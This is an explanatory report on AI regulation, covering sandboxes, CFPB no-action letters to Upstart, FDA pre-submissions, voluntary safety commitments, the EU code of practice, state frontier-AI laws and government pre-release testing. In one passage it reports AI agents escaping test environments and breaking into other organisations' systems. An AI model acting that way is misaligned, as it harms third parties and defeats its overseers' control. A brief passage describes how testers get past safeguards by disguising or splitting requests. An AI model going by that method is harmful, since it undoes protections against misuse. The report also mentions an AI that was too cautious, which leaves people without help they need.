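Utah has begun to collect evidence on the safety of AI itself. In early results that the state presented to the medical board, physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. The system tended to be too cautious, and most disagreements carried mild risks. Physicians checked every renewal at this stage, and the outside evaluation had only just started. The results are encouraging for routine renewals but provide little evidence of how the system performs when nobody checks first.

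### Do sandboxes suit frontier models?

The Utah pilots work by staying small until the evidence improves. But a frontier model can reach millions of people on launch day, and some of its most serious risks are too rare to appear in a small test.

A small test can miss rare but serious errors. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a test of *n* independent cases produces no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 500 acne patients, that is 0.6%. This result would be reassuring for a skin cream, where most errors do little damage. For a product with a million users, the same rate would mean 6,000 serious errors. Someone who deliberately misuses a model to attack a bank might not be among the 500 test users.

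Sandboxes are also small and slow compared with the industry. Spain admitted 12 systems to its first round. After a three-month wait for admission and several months of tests, a frontier developer may already have replaced the model, and the exit report would then describe one that few customers still use.

The report covers only the version that officials examined, even if the model stays on the market. Utah requires a written amendment to the agreement for later changes, which is manageable for an app that treats acne. But a frontier developer that needed a signature for each update would either update much less often or leave the sandbox.

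Jurisdiction is a further problem in the EU. National authorities run the national sandboxes, but the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A national exit report on a chatbot is therefore unlikely to settle whether the underlying model meets its own obligations, which the EU's code of practice sets out in more detail. The EU-level sandbox would involve the AI Office, but it would give smaller companies priority over the largest developers.

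Sandboxes fit much better where a company uses a frontier model for one well-defined purpose. Officials can list the users, the permitted actions and the cases that must go to a human, and a limited trial produces evidence about the task the product will later perform. A hospital or bank could test an assistant this way even if sandbox testing would not be useful for the underlying model.

### The criticism that sandboxes favour insiders

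A company in a sandbox gets months of officials' time, learns how they interpret unclear rules, and can show investors that it passed a selection process. Its competitors get none of this. In Utah, they must still follow the rule that the participant may ignore, because each agreement covers only the company that signed it. Participants may also influence future rules for everyone, since one purpose of Utah's programme is to recommend changes in the law.

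The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and argues that this makes the regulation less stable. A company that took no part in the experiments would have to adapt to results it had not anticipated.

Supporters of sandboxes can reply that informal briefings also favour insiders. Meta and Google can get a meeting with a regulator whenever they need one, and their lawyers know what to ask. A start-up with six employees usually has neither advantage. An open application procedure with published criteria, free entry and priority for small companies gives it a better chance than informal briefings do. The funding results from Britain partly support this, because young companies that investors know little about have most to gain from a regulator's attention.

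The reply is stronger where the results are public. Utah publishes its signed agreements, so a competitor can read what Nolla promised and ask for similar terms. Norway publishes its legal reasoning. Under the AI Act, a competitor of the start-up with the hiring tool can read the exit report only if the start-up and the authority both agree to release it. The start-up has little reason to share advice it spent months obtaining.

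## No-action letters and pre-submission meetings

Financial and medical regulators answered companies' questions in writing long before AI developers began briefing data protection authorities. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission have issued no-action letters for decades. The FDA answers written questions from medical device makers before they apply for permission to sell.

### Upstart's first letter

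Upstart runs an online platform that banks use to lend to consumers. Its AI model determines whether an applicant is offered an unsecured loan and at what interest rate. Besides credit records, the model uses facts such as education and employment history, which may help identify people with short credit histories who are likely to repay. Using these facts may also disadvantage groups that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects from lending discrimination. Regulators at the time believed a lender could break this law unintentionally if its model rejected more people from one group and the lender had no sufficient business reason.

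Upstart asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces this law, for a no-action letter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *CFPB's First No-Action Letter* (2017), infers from the undated request that Upstart filed it in late 2016 or early 2017. The bureau replied on 14 September 2017, so Upstart probably waited more than half a year. Upstart's platform had been arranging loans since 2014, so the wait did not delay its launch.

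In its no-action letter to Upstart, the CFPB (2017) wrote that its staff had "no present intention" to recommend action over how the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applied to the company's model. The letter covered the model only as Upstart had described it in its request and in a confidential compliance plan. If the facts Upstart gave were materially wrong, or if it broke a condition, the letter stopped applying and staff could recommend action over loans already made. The letter did not cover other companies with similar models.

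The letter did not bind the bureau either. Staff could withdraw it at any time for any reason, though they planned to warn Upstart first and hear its response. Under the policy the CFPB (2016) had adopted the year before, such letters did not bind courts, other regulators or people who sued the company, so a rejected applicant could still take Upstart to court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the policy's benefits a "slender reed".

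Still, Upstart had more to rely on than Meta did after its talks with the Irish regulator. Anyone could read in the letter which product the staff had considered, which law they had in mind and how long it would last. If the bureau had later sought a penalty for loans Upstart made while following the conditions, the letter would have helped Upstart argue that it lacked fair notice.

### The renewal in 2020

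The bureau issued a second letter, lasting 36 months, on 30 November 2020. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), the bureau itself, not just its staff, promised to take no action against Upstart under the equal credit law while the letter was in force. The promise now also covered the bureau's powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

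Upstart accepted heavier duties in return. It had to:

- notify the bureau of significant changes to the model before making them
- supply technical documentation and regular reports on how its customers and the model's performance were changing
- test the model for adverse effects on particular groups, and for accuracy within each group
- look for less discriminatory models that would still meet its business needs
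- compare its model with others on how many people could get credit
- give the bureau access to the software code it used to carry out this plan

The bureau had been receiving data every quarter since 2017. In its application for the second letter, Upstart (2020) reported that in 2019 its model approved 44% more people than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 4.79 percentage points lower. Upstart built the traditional model itself, so the figures are less convincing than an outside test would be. Still, they gave officials a view of a lending model in use, which a single meeting could not have done.

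The application also had to list the product's risks. Upstart wrote that its model might reject people from protected groups more often without enough business justification, or charge them more. It also acknowledged that bias in the training data might go undetected. The bureau publishes the applications it grants, so Upstart's critics could read this list as well as officials. Meta, by contrast, could show the Irish regulator its risk assessment in confidence.

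### Why Upstart gave the letter up

By 2020 Upstart had released nine major versions of its model and many minor ones in six years, which made the duty to report changes in advance the most burdensome condition. On 13 April 2022 the company told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables, and the CFPB asked for time to study them.

Rather than wait for the bureau's review, Upstart asked it to shorten the term of its no-action letter to 18 months, so that the letter would end on 30 May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the bureau treated this as a request for termination and ended the letter on 8 June. It agreed that its review would have kept Upstart from making quick business decisions.

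Upstart said it had to keep its risk models up to date during a period of significant economic change. It also cited the bureau's changing priorities. Officials had announced in May that they would move away from arrangements with individual companies. Both reasons are believable. A company loses less by giving up a promise from an agency that has lost interest in the programme.

When the bureau ended the letter, it neither accused Upstart of discrimination nor cleared it. The termination order said that the bureau "has not endorsed Upstart's model" and had not done the analysis needed to tell whether the model broke the equal credit law, although Upstart had been reporting to it for more than four years. The bureau could leave the question open for so long because a no-action letter only requires officials to decide that they prefer not to act.

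### The bureau's policy since then

In May 2022 the CFPB called its no-action letters and a related sandbox "ineffective", as Banking Dive reported, and complained that some companies had claimed benefits it had expressly not given them. Its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters*, which set up a new programme in January 2025, gave a fuller explanation of its objections. The bureau wrote that other companies had models similar to Upstart's, but Upstart became a leader in the market after receiving its letter. Upstart's shares began trading about two weeks after the letter was renewed, with an initial market value of $1.88 billion, and outside observers seem to have read the letter as an endorsement.

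This sequence does not prove that the letter caused Upstart's success. The bureau had better evidence that the letter could mislead people about fairness. After non-profit groups objected to the use of educational data, Upstart agreed to an independent monitor, who found "statistically and practically significant" disadvantages for Black applicants in loan approvals. Such a disparity does not settle whether the law was broken, and the monitor's work ended with the monitor and Upstart unable to agree on how to assess that.

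The January 2025 policy offered firmer promises than Upstart had received in 2017:

| | 2017 letter to Upstart | January 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Staff had no present intention to recommend action | The bureau would not act under the named laws |
| Could the company rely on it? | The letter did not bind the bureau | Yes, "reasonably" |
| Duration | Three years | Two years |
| If the product changed | Staff could revoke the letter | A material change ended the letter, unless the bureau approved an amendment |
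| Past conduct, once the letter ended | Open to action if the facts were wrong or Upstart broke a condition | Protected, unless a breach had harmed consumers or the bureau had granted the letter unlawfully |

Letters were also much harder to get. An applicant had to prove that its product addressed an unmet consumer need. The bureau would publish the application, take comments for 60 days and invite competitors to apply for the same relief, because it would no longer approve a letter for only one firm. Recipients could not advertise their letters. These rules address the complaint that such programmes favour insiders, but a start-up would have had to show its idea to rivals before knowing whether the bureau would grant the letter.

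The policy lasted four months before the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew it on 12 May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* lists nearly 70 guidance documents revoked that month. The bureau argued that no one's reliance on the documents obliged it to keep them, since companies understand that guidance is generally not binding. It added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

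The CFPB does not seem to have replaced the policy. In late November 2026 it was inviting applications on its innovation page, but only from companies that want to test new ways of presenting information to consumers. It warns them that a staff member's comment on an application, or lack of comment, "has no legal consequence whatsoever". An AI lender can still write to the CFPB about its model, but no published procedure sets out what legal effect a favourable reply would have.

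### Questions to the FDA

Makers of many medical devices need the FDA's permission before they can sell them. A company that misjudges what evidence the agency wants may run a two-year clinical trial and then have to run another. *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (FDA, 2025) explains the Q-Submission programme, which lets companies ask beforehand. The FDA also used this guidance to distinguish more clearly between questions that suit an informal exchange and those that need a formal request, usually a Pre-Submission.

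In a Pre-Submission, the company describes its device, what the device is for and how it plans to test it, then asks the FDA specific questions. A company with software for detecting skin cancer in photographs might ask whether 300 patients from three hospitals would be enough for its study. The FDA advises on the plan but does not review the finished results at this stage.

The FDA first checks that the request is complete. It aims to send written feedback within about 70 days, and at least five days before any meeting, so the two sides can spend the meeting on answers the company finds unclear or disagrees with. The company drafts the minutes, normally within 15 days of the meeting, and the FDA has 30 days to correct them. The agency charges no fee for this.

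The FDA says it intends to stand by its feedback if the later application is consistent with what the company described. It may change its advice if important new safety or effectiveness issues emerge from the company's data, advances in science or changes in medical practice. A company that has not started its clinical study within a year of receiving advice on the design should check that the advice still applies.

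Suppose the FDA accepts the plan for 300 patients, and the trial shows that the software misses more cancers on dark skin. The agency can ask for further tests without going back on its agreement, because it agreed to the design and could not have known the result. If the trial goes well and the FDA then demands 600 patients for no new reason, the company can point to the FDA's written answer. The company might still lose in court, because the guidance does not legally bind the agency. But it would have a stronger case than the e-cigarette makers who sued the FDA, because those companies had only general guidance that left open which studies would be enough.

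### Approving updates in advance

A Pre-Submission helps with the first version of a device, but makers of AI software also want to retrain it later. A significant change to an authorised device ordinarily needs a new application. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorise some of these changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan that it reviews as part of an application.

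In the plan, the company lists the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Each protocol includes what data the company will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update. The plan lets the company release an update without applying again, but only if the update fits the plan and passes the tests.

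An early example is Caption Guidance, software from Caption Health that the FDA authorised with a plan of this kind in February 2020, before the law mentioned such plans. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It guides them in moving the probe and indicates when the image is good enough. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists judged nearly 99% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

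Suppose the company retrains the software on more scans so that it works better on patients whose hearts are hard to see. If the plan covers this kind of retraining, the company tests the new version against the agreed thresholds, records the results and releases it. If the company also wants the software to diagnose heart failure, it has to apply again, because that is a new medical use.

Upstart's letter had no equivalent. The company had to announce significant changes, but the two sides had not agreed on a test for approving new versions, so officials had to start a review in April 2022. A list of permitted variables and fairness thresholds might have made that review much shorter. It would also have required agreement on how to measure fairness, which is harder to reach than agreement between the FDA and a device maker on whether a heart scan is clear. Upstart and its monitor later failed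 to agree on a measure.

### The price of a written answer

A written answer may take longer than an AI developer wants to wait. The FDA's 70 days are tolerable for a company planning a trial, but a chatbot developer could change its product several times in that period. Under the CFPB's January 2025 policy, public comments alone would have taken 60 days. Upstart could wait because it was already in business.

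A developer's risk in disclosing information to a regulator depends on who else can see it. The FDA generally keeps Pre-Submissions confidential, so a device maker can describe the weak points of its software without alerting competitors. But patients and rival companies cannot check what the agency advised. The CFPB published Upstart's application and the no-action letter but kept the detailed compliance plan secret. The public could read what the bureau had promised, but had much less information to judge whether the model was fair.

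A company also has to ask how long the programme will last. The CFPB adopted a no-action policy in 2016, revised it in 2019, abandoned it in 2022, wrote a new one in January 2025 and withdrew it that May. It could do so because it had created the policies itself. Congress wrote change control plans into law, so a new head of the FDA could refuse to approve further plans but could not abolish their legal basis with a notice in the Federal Register.

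## Voluntary commitments and how some become enforceable

In a voluntary commitment, a company makes a promise about its own conduct, usually in public and at a government's request. The government promises nothing in return, unlike in a no-action letter, where the authority makes the promise. Most voluntary commitments carry no penalty for breaking them, but a few have acquired one because legislators later based laws on them.

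### Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

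The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the companies' voluntary commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test major new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, reward people who report flaws, and mark AI-generated sound and images. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They also agreed to report publicly on new models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

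The document names no regulator or penalty. Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

The scope was also narrow. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose new model equalled its rivals' best could argue that it had promised nothing about that model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version instead compared a new model with the signatory's own most advanced one.

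The UK and South Korea obtained a second set of promises at a summit they hosted in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies made them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, with thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

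That is the strongest promise in either set because keeping it could mean giving up a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the Seoul text has no penalty either.

### Promises to act and promises to publish

| | Promises to act | Promises to publish |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Test models, protect weights, reward reports of flaws | A report on each significant new model, including its limits and safety tests |
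| Seoul, 2024 | Keep severe risks below the thresholds or hold the model back | A safety framework and information on how the company applies it |

Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish by looking for the document. Checking whether it restricts access to its model weights requires inspecting the company internally, and neither set of commitments made anyone responsible for doing that.

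Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the eight White House commitments by turning them into 30 yes-or-no questions and applying these to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on 75.6% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

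The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three criteria, which caps the average at 20.8%.

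These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that protects its model weights well but does not describe how gets zero, even though it may have good security reasons for withholding the details. Other scores were generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through a partnership with the child safety group Thorn, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or images passed the questions on marking such content. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how many promises the companies kept. The study also has no figures from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed behaviour.

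### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had signed both sets of commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. The release did not include a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In early April, a Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller version on 28 April.

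In late August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the governments and outside testers involved in each release. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. According to TIME magazine, Google also said the institute had received this model only after its release.

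The parliamentarians' reading was the more natural one. A model that anyone can open in a browser has been released, even if it is labelled experimental, and a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the product. But neither text sets a date for the report or defines an experimental release. Google could therefore say that it had published what it promised, only later than its critics wanted, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

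### The EU code of practice

The EU has given voluntary promises more weight by connecting them to companies' existing legal duties. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Both articles are general. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains in much more detail how a company can comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

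*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that it was too restrictive. None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list.

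A signatory can prove that it complies with the Act by showing that it follows the code. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it, which it says gives them "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". Non-signatories such as Meta have to prove compliance some other way. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they should explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing those measures with the code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

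The Commission's promise is an assurance about how it will supervise signatories. It gives no guarantee that their models are lawful.

Signatories can withdraw at any time, but their duties under the Act remain. Breaking the code is not automatically an offence, but the company loses its easiest proof of compliance. If it has also broken the Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account commitments made under the code, according to Article 101 as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the article does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. A company that followed most of the code can probably expect a lower fine, while one that signed and then ignored it can hardly claim that it did not know what the Commission expected.

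The code also addresses late reports like Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety report by the time they place a model with systemic risk on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The public may see only a summary, but the AI Office will notice if the report is missing.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as "very cooperative".

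Some developers received no request in this first round. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said this was because officials had already been in close dialogue with them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Informal contact seems to have spared these companies a request, at least for a while.

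During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model gained access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

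In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

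Both companies have signed the whole code, so signing does not prevent an investigation. Whether the Act applies is less certain, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers doubt that the Commission has authority over conduct inside a laboratory. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers these tests, the companies' promises in the code matter much less, because a fine requires a breach of the Act.

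The office also has few people for this work. In July it had 34 staff in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

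### How Article 93 binds both sides

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can make a developer's offer legally binding. Suppose the AI Office evaluates a model and finds that it makes attacks on hospital computers much easier. Before the Commission requests any measures, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

In the dialogue, the developer offers to limit the model's hacking functions to security firms it has vetted and to report to the office every month. The Commission does not have to accept, but if it does, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to make the commitments binding by decision and declare that "there are no further grounds for action".

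From then on the developer can no longer drop the restriction in a routine update, the way it could drop a promise on its website. The Commission has also limited itself by stating in a formal decision that the case is over. That decision comes from the body with the power to make it and concerns a specific set of facts, so it is far closer to the precise assurance that EU courts protect than anything an official might say in a briefing.

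The European Commission can reopen proceedings that could lead to a fine even after it has closed a case by making a developer's commitments binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this on grounds that include a breach of those commitments, misleading information behind the decision to close the case, and a significant change in the systemic risk. The last ground could matter a great deal for AI, since a new way around the safeguards might change the risk a month after the decision.

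Lawfare compares the procedure to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering commitments, with no finding that it broke the law. Microsoft did this in 2009, when it promised to show Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. It later left the screen out of an update for more than a year, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million for breaking the commitment, without having to prove the original competition case.

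Developers have reason to offer commitments early. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. By early December 2026, the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic had not led to a published commitment decision.

### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

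California and New York made the Seoul promise a legal duty. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer qualifies as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident.

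The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released, which would rule out a delay like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally allowed much larger fines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law.

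| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |

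Suppose a developer's framework states that outside experts will test the safeguards of any model above a certain danger level before release, but the developer releases such a model without the tests. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer would face bad publicity, while in California the attorney general can seek a penalty for the broken promise without showing that the release harmed anyone.

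A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so damage to its reputation and attention from other regulators may deter it more than the fine. By comparison, the EU's 3% would come to $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

A company can also make its framework easier to satisfy. SB 53 lets it change the document if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it can choose vague wording from the start. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself rated as high-risk for cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act by itself over long periods. Because OpenAI had written the disputed sentence, an attorney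 general who read it more strictly would have had to challenge the company's interpretation of its own words.

### Do voluntary commitments lead to law or delay it?

The White House presented its commitments in 2023 as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were valuable but had to lead to regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul promises on similar terms, Tech Monitor reported. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected new laws to take time and thought the commitments could provide some accountability and a framework for later government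 action.

California fits this account well. By the time it passed SB 53, the largest developers had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, so the state was asking them to keep doing something they already did. That reduced the work of complying and made the law harder to oppose. Building on those frameworks also limited what the law requires, because each company still decides how much risk is too much.

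The EU is weaker evidence that voluntary commitments become enforceable. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments, and the duties for general-purpose models would probably have come without them. The commitments may have influenced the details of the EU's code of practice.

Critics worry that a public promise makes a problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warn that it can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The British government gave critics some grounds for concern in 2024. Politico had reported that three of four leading developers had yet to give the UK's testing institute the early access to models they had promised. When Computer Weekly asked when commitments would become mandatory, the government answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit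 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

The promised move to binding federal rules has been slow. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary commitments survived, perhaps because they carried no penalty and so nobody needed to repeal them. In September 2026, more than three years after the first companies signed, the White House was collecting signatures for another voluntary accord. A company can therefore wait years for the regulations that were supposed to replace its promise. This does not prove that the commitments caused the delay, since Congress might have moved no faster without them.

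## Government testing before release in the United States and the United Kingdom

In 2023, developers promised the White House that outsiders would test their models, but did not specify who. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now do some of this testing. Since June 2026, an executive order has also given US intelligence and security agencies a leading role in the process.

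### How a test works

Testers mainly want to know what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. To measure ability, they need a version that does not refuse, because a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). To test the safeguards, testers need the version that customers will get.

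Suppose a developer gives CAISI access to an unrestricted and a restricted version of a coding model. The testers count how many practice networks the unrestricted version can break into. They then ask the restricted version for the same help, perhaps disguising the request as homework or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. If the unrestricted version breaks into most of the networks and the restricted version provides that help after an afternoon of such requests, the developer knows that its safeguards need work. It can strengthen them and ask for another test, or launch on the planned day anyway.

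The institutes usually report how a model compares with others. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, about two weeks after its release. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model they tested. The institutes did not set a score above which a model would be too dangerous to sell.

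Evaluators from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. A company that gives CAISI access to its model should therefore expect other agencies, including some with legal powers that CAISI lacks, to learn about any weaknesses the testers find.

### The American agreements

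CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In August 2024 it announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first.

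The announcement describes the agreements only in outline:

| Question | What the announcement of 5 May discloses |
|---|---|
| When can CAISI test a model? | Before release and afterwards |
| What does it receive? | Often a version with weaker safeguards or none |
| Where can it test? | In classified environments, among others |
| What are the tests for? | Sharing information, voluntary product improvements, and understanding what AI can do |
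| How long does a test last? | Nothing |
| What must a developer do about a bad result? | Nothing specific, since improvements are voluntary |

CAISI also reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. If it carried out all of them after the first agreements, that is about two a month. But the figure combines tests before and after release, and the announcement does not break it down by company or give the number of tests that led a developer to change something. The figure is good evidence that CAISI had regular access to models, but it provides little evidence of what that access achieved.

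In the same announcement, CAISI described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of that month, Senator Ted Budd sent the White House a letter asking it to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that the research helps American developers of models and benchmarks (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

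CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his appointment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the head of NIST, who had taken office on 30 June, became acting director. A developer that had built a working relationship with CAISI in the spring was dealing with new leadership by the summer.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier models in May, with the heads of leading AI companies present. He cancelled the event, saying the text might have become a "blocker" to innovation, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the draft would have let companies share their models with the government 14 to 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June reduced the maximum to 30 days.

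Under section 3(a), the director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the classified threshold for a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the system. The threshold concerns only hacking, so giving dangerous help with biological weapons would not by itself make a model covered.

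Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. First, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.

Second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and the order sets no minimum. In the text published by the White House, the period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get a model early, for instance to find and repair flaws in their own systems. News reports often describe it instead as the 30 days before public release. If a company plans to give its partners the model on 1 November and launch it publicly on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 2 October, two months before the launch.

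Third, the developer and the government "collaborate" to choose the partners. Section 2(c) of the order directs CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The government therefore wants to know how much damage a covered model could do, and also wants defenders to have the model first.

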